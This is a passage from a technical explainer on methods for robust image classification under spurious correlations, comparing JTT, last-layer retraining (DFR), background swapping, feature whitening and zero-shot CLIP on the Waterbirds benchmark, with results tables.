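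*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* includes a formula for how well this should work. Let ρ be the share of training pictures in which the background matches the bird, and let ε be the share on which the first network's prediction differs from what the background suggests. If ε is the same in every group, the network gets a fraction ε of the majority pictures wrong and a fraction 1 − ε of the minority pictures. The minority share of its mistakes is then

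(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, minority pictures make up 72% of the mistakes but 5% of the training set. Their share of the mistakes drops quickly as the network relies less on the background, falling to 32% at ε = 0.1.

### Just Train Twice

The best-known method of this kind is JTT, from *Just Train Twice*. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

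1. Train a first network with ERM for 60 epochs.
2. Collect all the training pictures that it misclassifies. These are the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each picture in the error set 100 times and every other picture once.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM.

The first network has to be trained with early stopping and a strong penalty on its weights. Otherwise it could memorize the whole training set, leaving the error set empty. When the JTT team varied the length of the first stage from 20 to 100 epochs, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side.

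The error set captured 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 of the 56, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The published rates imply an error set of about 257 pictures:

| Group | Training pictures | In the error set (approximate) | Share of the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 16% |
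| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 48% |

More than half of the error set comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water. According to the team, this is because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training pictures, so the first network tends to predict "landbird" in uncertain cases. The formula does not account for this tendency because it uses the same rate of mismatch between prediction and background for every group.

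Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. The counts in the table suggest why. In the original training set, 85% of the pictures with water and under 2% of those with forest show a waterbird. In the new training set, the figures are about 68% and 56%, so the background hardly helps predict the bird. Without the 136 extra waterbirds on water, the figures would be about 13% and 56%, and water would instead predict a landbird.

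The choice of individual pictures seems to matter much less than the mix of groups. Replacing every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Keeping the error set fixed also helps. Updating it every 10 epochs during the second stage gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, updating every 20 epochs gave 72.1%, and updating every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. This may be why CVaR DRO, which always concentrates on the pictures with the highest current loss, reached only 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among the pictures it emphasized kept changing, between 1% and 10%.

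JTT's 86.7% closes three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO in the team's comparison, but that score depends on using validation group labels to choose the settings. Without them, JTT scored 62.5%. JTT with a repetition factor of 1 instead of 100 is the same as ERM, so a good validation set should keep it from doing worse than ERM, but the larger search by Idrissi and colleagues showed that this doesn't guarantee an improvement.

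### Other ways to use a first model

*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks at the same time and deliberately makes the first one biased. The first network's loss on a picture is

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting, 0.5 in the JTT team's Waterbirds runs. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies a picture's influence on training by p^q. A picture with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%, so the network concentrates on pictures it already finds easy. The second network then gives each picture the weight

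first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

For example, a waterbird on land with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.8. These weights change throughout training, whereas JTT sets its weights once.

*Environment inference* uses the first model's outputs to divide the training set in two. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, keep the first model fixed and search for the split that makes the labels for a given output differ most between the two parts, or "environments". They prove that if the model uses only the spurious attribute, the best split separates the examples that follow the usual link between attribute and label from those that break it. On Waterbirds, most of the minority pictures ended up in the same part, although the first model used the bird as well as the background. Group DRO trained on the two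 inferred parts reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for Group DRO with the true groups.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) changes the features that the second network learns. For each training picture, it picks others of the same class for which the first model made a different prediction, and trains the network to give them similar features. It also picks pictures of the other class with the same prediction, and trains the network to separate them. The features of a waterbird on a lake thus become more like those of a waterbird in a forest and less like those of a landbird on a lake. On Waterbirds, the first model's predictions matched the background 94.7% of the time, and the second network reached 88.5%. With pairs chosen by class alone, the second network reached only 62.3%, about the same as ERM.

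ExMap, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, infers groups from heatmaps instead of from the first model's mistakes. It computes a heatmap for each validation picture, showing how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, and then clusters the heatmaps. Pictures that the model classified by the water should fall into a different cluster from those it classified by the bird. Each combination of cluster and class then serves as a group for another method, such as JTT or last-layer retraining.

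The table shows the scores and the group labels used to obtain them. GEORGE, an older method, clusters a network's internal features instead of heatmaps. The neural classification tree, from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, sends correctly and wrongly classified pictures to separate branches, each with its own classifier.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy |
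|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Validation | 78.0% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 44.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7%; 83.8% in a re-run by Zhang and colleagues |
| JTT | None | 62.5% |
| Environment inference | None in training; settings partly from earlier work that used them | 78.7% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Validation | 88.5% |
| GEORGE with Group DRO | None | 76.2% |
| GEORGE with last-layer retraining | None | 91.7% |
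| ExMap with JTT | None | 86.9% |
| ExMap with last-layer retraining | None | 92.5% |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% |

Environment inference is hard to place in this ranking. Zhang and colleagues got 77.2% when they re-ran it, close to the original score, but two later comparisons list 87.3%.

ExMap has the highest score, slightly above the 92.1% that Chakraborty and colleagues list for last-layer retraining with the true groups. Most of its gain over GEORGE seems to come from the retraining. Replacing Group DRO with last-layer retraining in the second stage raised GEORGE's score by 15.5 points, while clustering heatmaps instead of features added only 0.8.

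The Waterbirds validation set also makes the clustering less important. Its backgrounds are already balanced within each class, so balancing the two classes would balance all four groups. Retraining with random clusters might work nearly as well as retraining with the inferred ones. A validation set with the training set's skewed proportions would be a better test of the clustering.

A separate test gives some support to the heatmaps. When the team removed the backgrounds from the test pictures, average accuracy fell by 17.5 points with ExMap, 23.3 with GEORGE and 29.9 with retraining on the true groups.

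### When the first model's errors mislead

All the methods that use a first model's mistakes need that model to rely on the spurious attribute. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to classify digits by shape, and colour was the spurious attribute. They varied the proportion of wrong labels, and shape became less predictive as it rose. When more than 20% of labels were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, the first model used colour, and environment inference worked. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the first model used shape, ERM did well, and environment inference failed. Replacing the first model with one built to use only colour made the method work at every noise level, so the choice of first model seems to explain the failure.

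This could become a problem as pretrained networks improve. A first network that recognizes most of the birds would make few mistakes, and fewer of those mistakes would come from the background. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* acknowledges the same limit for its tree, which cannot isolate minority pictures if they are easy to learn.

Label errors cause a different problem, because JTT can't distinguish a landbird in a forest that was mislabeled as a waterbird from a real waterbird on land that the first network got wrong. If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped at random, about 240 pictures would be mislabeled, as many as the two minority groups contain together. A first network that relied on the background would put nearly all of them in the error set, and the second network would be trained on each wrong label 100 times per epoch.

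The released dataset may contain a mild version of this problem. The towhees, meadowlarks and pewees that are probably mislabelled as waterbirds could account for some of the 136 waterbirds on water in JTT's error set, but nobody seems to have checked. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes a weighting method for data with both problems and includes Waterbirds in its experiments.

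Zhang and colleagues measured how errors in the inferred groups affect accuracy. On another set of coloured digits, they started with the correct colour of every digit and replaced a quarter of these values at random. JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.4% to 43.6%, and Correct-N-Contrast's fell from 80.6% to 53.2%.

### Why some extra assumption is necessary

No method can reliably work out which feature is spurious from pictures and labels alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this and illustrate it with an example that has two clues, which can be thought of as the shape and colour of a digit. The data come from two sources of equal size, but the learning algorithm does not know which example came from which source. There are two possibilities:

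- Shape is reliable. It agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- Colour is reliable. It agrees with the label 85% of the time in both sources, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

In both cases, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the combined data and colour in 85%. The combinations also occur at the same rates, with both clues agreeing with the label in 63.75% of examples, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the combined data must therefore treat the two cases alike. If it learns to use colour, it will fail on a new source where only shape is reliable, and vice versa.

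Their theorem generalizes the example by showing that, whatever process produced the data, a different process with different reliable features could have produced the same data.

Lin and colleagues then built both cases as image datasets and tested several methods on a new source where the unreliable clue matched the label only 10% of the time. Environment inference scored 67.2% when shape was reliable and 17.8% when colour was reliable. Learning from Failure scored 21.2% and 74.2% in the same two cases. A method given the source of each training example scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

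Methods without group labels therefore depend on an assumption, usually that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the real one. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. It trains two networks side by side, and trains the second to rely on features the first does not use. This helps only if the first network relies on the background, because if it has learned to recognize the birds, the second learns to avoid using them.

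Waterbirds is an easier case than the digits because, apart from labelling mistakes, the kind of bird determines the label. The 240 minority pictures are therefore evidence against using the background to predict the label. Without them, that evidence has to come from something other than the labels.

### Swapping the backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer get that evidence from a small number of labels that mark where the bird is. Their method, automated background swapping, has three steps:

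1. Train a small network to tell which patches of a picture belong to the bird. For Waterbirds, this took 287 pictures with labelled patches, about 6% of the training set.
2. Use this network to separate the bird from the background in every training picture, and fill the hole in the background with an image-generating network.
3. Train the classifier on new combinations, in which each bird appears on a randomly chosen background. The birds are also resized, moved and rotated at random.

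The method needs no background labels. It picks one of the two classes with equal probability, then takes the background from a random picture of that class. Because of the 95/5 rule, both kinds of bird appear on water about as often as on land.

The team compared the method with others on the full training set and on a version without the two minority groups:

| Method | Extra information used | Full training set | No minority groups |
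|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining, weighted by the first model's loss | None | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | Group labels | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier method using masks | A mask for every picture | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | Patch labels for 287 pictures | Over 92.7% | 92.2% |

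Without minority pictures in the training data, every method that reweights the existing data did worse than ERM. This includes the method in the second row, which, like JTT, emphasizes pictures on which a first model does poorly. A first model that relies on the background classifies almost all the remaining pictures correctly, and its few mistakes are unrelated to mismatched backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that every group appears in training for their method.

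Background swapping barely lost accuracy because it creates the missing combinations of bird and background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which starts from vision-language models, also reports more than 90% in this setting.

Waterbirds suits background swapping unusually well because its pictures are already composites. The swapped training pictures therefore resemble the test pictures, including the seams around the birds. The method also beat competing methods on other datasets, including one for which a text-to-image model generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes, so its success does not depend on this resemblance. But it works only when the spurious attribute is in the background, so it could not help with CelebA, where the attribute is the person's gender.

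### Choosing which pictures to train on

Another way to change the data is to train on a selected part of it. *Mind the Tail* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each picture by a small number of active "concepts", such as a branch or a bird feeder. It then builds up a subset by adding the pictures that most increase

the sum over all concepts of log(1 + the concept's total activation in the subset).

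The logarithm favours rare concepts. Raising a concept's total from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the score, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01. A second term gives a picture a higher score for concepts it shares with similar pictures, so that the subset does not fill up with unusual pictures.

On Waterbirds, the selection includes many minority pictures, although it uses no group labels. To find out whether this explained the results, the team drew other subsets with the same number of pictures from each group but chose the pictures in other ways. Each subset was 10% of the training set, or about 480 pictures. The last column shows how often the classifier identified a bird correctly on all four replacement backgrounds.

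| Subset | Minority share | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Same groups, random pictures | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Same groups, easy pictures | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Same groups, difficult pictures | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Concept-based selection | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

Matching the group proportions accounted for 70% of the method's gain in worst-group accuracy over a random subset. The choice of pictures within the groups added another 4.9 points. Little of that second gain seems to come from the model relying less on the background, because the random matched subset did almost as well in the last column. The selected pictures may be better examples of the birds.

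Choosing difficult pictures cancelled the whole benefit of the better proportions, so being hard to classify does not in itself make a picture useful for training. The JTT team similarly found that random pictures from the same groups worked about as well as the ones the first network got wrong.

Concept-based selection reduces the harm of training on a small set, but it did not beat using all the data. The full set gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.1%, and the best result with selection was 79.8%, using 70% of the images.

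## Retraining only the last layer

An ERM network that labels a mallard in a forest as a landbird may never have learned to recognize waterbirds, and fixing that would require training the whole network differently. But if the network can recognize waterbirds and its last layer just gives more weight to the trees, retraining that layer should be enough.

In ResNet-50, the layers before the last one turn a picture into 2,048 numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. Some features respond mostly to the bird and others mostly to the scenery, so the weights determine how much the bird and the scenery each affect the scores.

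Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the last layer's weights are the main problem. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), keeps the features of an ERM network and fits new last-layer weights on group-balanced data.

### Testing the bird and the background separately

To find out what ERM networks learn, Kirichenko and colleagues made new versions of Waterbirds and saved the birds and backgrounds separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version, then tested it on ordinary composites and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracies. The grey images have no backgrounds to tell groups apart, so their worst group is the class with the lower accuracy.

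| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Removing the background raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points for the network trained with the usual 95% link between bird type and background, bringing it within 2 points of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even the network that had seen no minority pictures could tell the birds apart once the background was removed, although it did badly on ordinary pictures.

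The network in the bottom row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary pictures. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently lower worst-group accuracy by itself, so a low score doesn't prove that a network uses the background as a clue.

The team also reversed the task, so the network had to identify the background and the bird became the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary pictures and 93.1% on pictures with the birds removed. This suggests that networks use whatever else in the picture predicts the label, rather than having a general bias toward backgrounds.

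The scores themselves suggest why new weights could help. For a network trained on Waterbirds, the team found that

score for the whole picture ≈ score for the bird alone + score for the background alone.

Suppose a mallard contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a forest background contributes −3 (illustrative figures). The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". Halving the background's influence would raise the total to +0.5 and correct the classification without changing how the network represents the mallard.

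### Deep Feature Reweighting, step by step

On Waterbirds, DFR works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer, run the validation pictures through the rest, and save their features. Rescale each feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Draw a sample with the same number of pictures from every group. The full validation set allows 133 per group, or 532 in total.
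4. Fit a logistic regression to the sample. This is a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each class. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, pushes many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

The ten samples all contain the same waterbirds, because each waterbird group has only 133 validation pictures. Only the landbirds vary.

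The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. The team fitted the classifier on half of the validation set, chose the strength that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the classifier on the full validation set.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% published for Group DRO. Adjusted average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the error rate on data with the same group proportions as the training set would triple, from 1.9% to 5.8%.

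The penalty matters because there are almost four times as many features as pictures. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%. Refitting more of the network didn't help. Retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and training every layer from scratch on the balanced validation pictures gave 35.6%.

The quality of the original classifier mattered little. One ERM network, trained with a stronger weight penalty, had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and retraining its last layer raised that to 88.0%.

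Retraining the last layer reduces a network's use of the background but may not end it. Chakraborty and colleagues found that removing the backgrounds lowered average accuracy by 29.9 points even after retraining on the true groups. That is hard to reconcile with the 94% that ERM networks scored on grey backgrounds, unless the two teams replaced the backgrounds differently. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined DFR on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

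### How much the features owe to ImageNet

The networks in these experiments did not start from nothing. Like most Waterbirds networks, they had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much this contributed:

| Where the features come from | Worst group before retraining | Worst group after retraining |
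|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet only | Not applicable | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |

Most of the ability to recognize the birds therefore comes from pretraining on ImageNet. The 4,795 training pictures are probably too few to teach it from scratch. On CelebA, which has far more pictures, retraining the last layer reached 85.0% without any pretraining.

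*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that ERM always learns the right features. It proves that, under its assumptions, a small two-layer network quickly learns the spurious feature and barely learns the real one. This need not conflict with the results for a pretrained ResNet-50, which can recognize many birds before it is trained on Waterbirds.

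But pretraining isn't always necessary. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy handwritten digit on top and a harder image below, where the harder image determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a network with a retrained last layer could classify the harder image almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit matched in every training picture, this failed for the hardest images, which were photographs of cars and trucks.

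### Do specialized methods learn better features?

DFR can also help compare the features that different training methods learn. If researchers retrain the last layer of each network on the same balanced data, any remaining difference in performance should come mostly from the features.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of models trained with ERM and with several methods that balance groups or classes. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for Group DRO. Group DRO had lost its 22-point lead, and the remaining gap is about the size of the sampling error.

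Retraining also did not improve the best Group DRO networks, which suggests their last layers were already close to optimal. Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from better last-layer weights on much the same features. Across the team's six datasets, no specialized method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining.

The choice of network made a larger difference. The team trained 78 models on Waterbirds, varying the architecture and the pretraining. Before retraining, many had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, whatever their average accuracy. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was higher for models with a higher original average accuracy, and the relationship was roughly linear. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had no clear advantage over convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

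The best result came from ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with ERM alone and 97.2% after retraining. If about 7% of the waterbird test pictures really show landbirds, as the species names suggest, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score about 93%. A score of 97.2% would then mean the network had learned to repeat many of the labelling mistakes.

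Training the whole network on Waterbirds barely improved the scores of some of these models. Izmailov and colleagues got 94.0% from a ConvNeXt Large when they fitted only its last layer, and 94.3% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. They point out that ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

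Features mattered more on CelebA and FMoW, where training on the dataset itself improved every model the team tried. ERM with a retrained last layer reached 50.6% accuracy on the worst FMoW region, compared with 47.6% for the best entry on the WILDS leaderboard at the time. This comparison favors retraining, because the paper's retraining images came from the same years as its test images.

Random erasing, a common way of altering training pictures by blanking out a block of each one, seems to make the features worse. It lowered the retrained network's accuracy on Waterbirds. The team suggests that a block can easily cover the whole bird but rarely covers all of the background, so the network learns to rely more on the background.

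### The objection about group labels

DFR trains on validation images, which have group labels and balanced backgrounds. Most other methods use these images only to choose a model. Comparing DFR with JTT, which uses validation labels only for tuning, is therefore not quite fair.

Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly every method already needs these labels for tuning, and that anyone who has them should use them to find a better model. This is sensible advice for practitioners, but it leaves unclear how much of the benefit comes from the method and how much from the data.

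LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) show how valuable the validation data are in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. When they added half of the Waterbirds validation set to the training set of an ordinary network with balanced classes, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 81.9% without any last-layer retraining.

They then used the same half to retrain the last layer in four ways, of which only group balancing uses group labels in the retraining itself:

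| Use of the held-out half | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Added to ordinary training | 81.9% | 67.2% |
| Last layer retrained, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Last layer retrained, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% |

On Waterbirds, balancing the classes worked as well as balancing the groups. But LaBonte and colleagues note that the backgrounds in the validation set are already balanced within each class. CelebA's validation set is not balanced this way, and balancing the groups there scored 13 points higher than balancing the classes.

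SELF (selective last-layer finetuning) compares the finished ERM network with a copy saved earlier in training, picks the held-out pictures on which their predictions differ most, and needs class labels only for those. It then adjusts the existing last layer instead of replacing it. The idea is that the two copies rely on the background to different degrees, so they should disagree most where the bird and the background conflict. On Waterbirds this raised the minority share of the selected pictures from 50% to 67%. Random selection still scored 91.1%, so most of the gain again came from the balanced validation set.

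A stricter test uses only the training set. LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing only the classes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.4%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training on the full set, and the best of four splits reached 77.4%. The 5% share is about 240 pictures, of which only about three would show a waterbird on land. The same procedure raised accuracy on CelebA from 66.3% to 74.1%.

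*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* describes another way to do without group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) retrain the last layer on pictures held back from the training set, giving more weight to those the ERM network predicts poorly. In an example with two minority groups, the four groups received a fairly balanced 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. In Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, a method of this kind scored 78.6% on Waterbirds.

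### Why the new layer needs new pictures

At about the same time, Nguyen and colleagues developed a similar method called classifier retraining on independent splits. It divides the training set in two, trains the whole network on one part with ERM, and then retrains only the last layer on the other part with Group DRO. Only the second part needs group labels.

When the team reserved 30% of the training set for the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%. They used the validation set only to choose models, so this result answers part of the objection to DFR. It is also impressive because 30% of the training set contains only about 17 waterbirds on land. When they reserved 10%, which contains about six, worst-group accuracy was 83.5%.

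When the team used the same pictures for both stages, accuracy fell to 75.2%. A network that has memorized a training picture gives it features that don't resemble those of new pictures from the same group, so the last layer is fitted to features that differ from those it has to classify at test time. Nguyen et al. and Kirichenko et al. both show this difference in plots of the features.

Reusing training images lowers accuracy by different amounts in different studies. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew DFR's balanced samples from the original training set, it still scored 90.2%, and its adjusted average was 97.0%, much closer to ERM's. They tuned the class weights and the L1 penalty on the validation set, while Nguyen's team kept standard settings. This difference may explain much of the gap between their results.

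The last layer needs training pictures from the minority groups, even if the rest of the network doesn't. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network without any, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Retraining its last layer on a balanced sample that included them raised this to 89.9%. Roder and Schweighofer found a figure of 15.1% for last-layer retraining without minority groups, probably because the new layer had no birds on mismatched backgrounds to learn from either.

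### Whitening the features

Failure may come from badly chosen weights. Holstege and colleagues find that a linear classifier gives more weight to the background partly because of how much each feature varies.

Their argument starts with the directions along which the features vary independently across the training data. Call the variance along direction *j* λⱼ, and let vⱼ be the typical size of that direction's contribution to the classifier's score. A common penalty on the squared weights then adds

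τ × (v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …)

to the loss, where τ is the strength of the penalty. Directions with a large variance are cheap to use. If the background varied with a variance of 25 and the bird with a variance of 1, for example, an equal contribution from the background would cost one twenty-fifth as much. The classifier would lean towards the background even if both were equally good clues.

*Whitening* removes this preference by rotating the features onto these directions and rescaling each one to a variance of one, so that no direction has an advantage because of its variance. Whitening requires neither group labels nor knowledge of the spurious attribute. Standardization, the simpler rescaling that DFR uses, sets the variance of each feature to one but leaves the correlations between features. If hundreds of features respond to water together, their shared direction can still have a very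 large variance.

The team tested whitening on linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a network's fixed features. On Waterbirds, averaged over ten runs, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and 23.6 points over standardized ones, so standardizing lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Whitening also improved DFR and the automatic reweighting method on Waterbirds.

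The gain for DFR may depend on the unusual version of the dataset used in these experiments. That version has a skewed validation set, so a balanced sample from it contains 52 images, and the classifier's built-in biases have more influence with so little data. The usual validation set would leave less room for improvement.

Whitening can greatly inflate directions that barely vary, which are often noise, so the team uses an adjusted estimate of the variances to limit this. The method also assumes that the high-variance directions are the misleading ones. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, whitening made no significant difference to an ordinary probe. The team suggests that negation words may not be a "simple" feature in this sense.

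### Editing the features

HSFM, the method of Yazdan Parast and colleagues, also leaves the network frozen but changes the examples that its last layer learns from. On Waterbirds, it starts with the features of 16 training pictures from each class. It then forms a "hard set" from the 64 validation pictures with the highest loss in each class.

Next, the method trains the last layer for 15 steps on the 32 sets of features and measures the loss on the hard set. It works backwards through those steps to calculate how each training feature should change to lower that loss, and edits the features accordingly. After 15 rounds of editing, it updates the last layer on the edited features. It runs this whole cycle 40 times, with a new hard set each time. This is a form of meta-learning, because the method optimizes what the classifier learns from as well as the classifier itself. The full run takes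 a few minutes on one GPU.

The team fed the edited features into an image generator to see what the edits did. In the examples they show, the edits moved waterbirds from water to land and landbirds from land to water. The method had apparently created something like the missing minority-group images without using group labels.

HSFM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.1%, up from 74.6% for ERM. The paper lists 92.3% for DFR, but Kirichenko and colleagues originally reported 92.9%. With either figure, HSFM's lead over DFR is smaller than the sampling error of about one point. HSFM also takes its hard examples from the balanced validation set and uses group labels to select models, so part of the objection to DFR applies to it.

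The advantage was clearer on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in different settings that has only 81 validation pictures. HSFM scored 77.2% and DFR 72.8%, perhaps because DFR has to fit its classifier directly to those few pictures.

Like every method that freezes the network, HSFM depends on the features it starts with. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 82.7% to 92.6% with ConvNeXt, but from 68.4% to only 80.5% with the frozen image features of CLIP, a vision-language model.

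## Pretrained vision-language models on Waterbirds

A vision-language model can classify the Waterbirds test images without training on the dataset, so the skewed training set can't explain its mistakes. They could come from its pretraining data, the wording of its prompt, or the odd look of a bird pasted onto a photograph. Its score is the same for the standard dataset and the variant with a 100% link between bird type and background, because the two differ only in their training data.

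### Classifying a picture from a description

The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder and text encoder turn images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that an image and its text would have similar embeddings.

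Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, give the usual recipe for zero-shot classification, meaning classification without training on the task. For Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. Write a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird".
2. Compute the embedding t of each description.
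3. Compute the embedding z of the test picture.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the picture and each description, cos(z, t) = (z · t) / (|z| |t|). It is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. Choose the class with the higher similarity.

If an image of a mallard in a bamboo forest has a similarity of 0.24 to the waterbird description and 0.25 to the landbird description (illustrative figures), the model classifies it as a landbird.

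The table lists zero-shot results from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, from Roder and Schweighofer, and from *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same type. B, L and bigG are vision transformer sizes, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Source | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
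| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 41.4% | 68.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9% | 83.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 51.3% | 74.5% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | 50.9% | 72.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG-14 | Roder and Schweighofer | 31.5% | 60.0% |

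These scores are poor. Random guessing would give about 50% in every group, and labelling every picture "landbird" would give a plain test average of 77.8%. Even a ResNet-50 trained on the skewed Waterbirds data usually has a worst-group accuracy above 60%, which is higher than CLIP's.

Larger models don't do better on Waterbirds. Sarridis and colleagues found something similar when they tested 194 vision-language models on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto urban or country backgrounds beside a second misleading object. When only model size varied, worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average for larger models, although it rose with size about as often as it fell. The pretraining data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. The study did not include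 Waterbirds.

### The words "waterbird" and "landbird"

The class names contain the names of the backgrounds, so a sparrow pasted onto a lake may match "a photo of a waterbird" because of the lake. Sarridis and colleagues avoided this problem in UrbanCars, where the classes are urban and country cars, by using prompts such as "a photo of a sports car" and "a photo of a jeep car".

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured how far the embedding of "a photo of a waterbird" lay from each group of pictures in Waterbirds, allowing for the group's spread. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the embedding was closer to pictures of landbirds on water than to pictures of waterbirds on land.

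CLIP may also have learned too little about the birds. "Landbird" is a rare word in captions, and the dataset's definition is partly arbitrary, since it counts kingfishers as landbirds. The method in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022), which uses language to direct a classifier's attention to the right part of the picture, beat both zero-shot CLIP and a linear classifier on CLIP's features. The paper uses this comparison to show that large models may lack detailed knowledge of a particular task.

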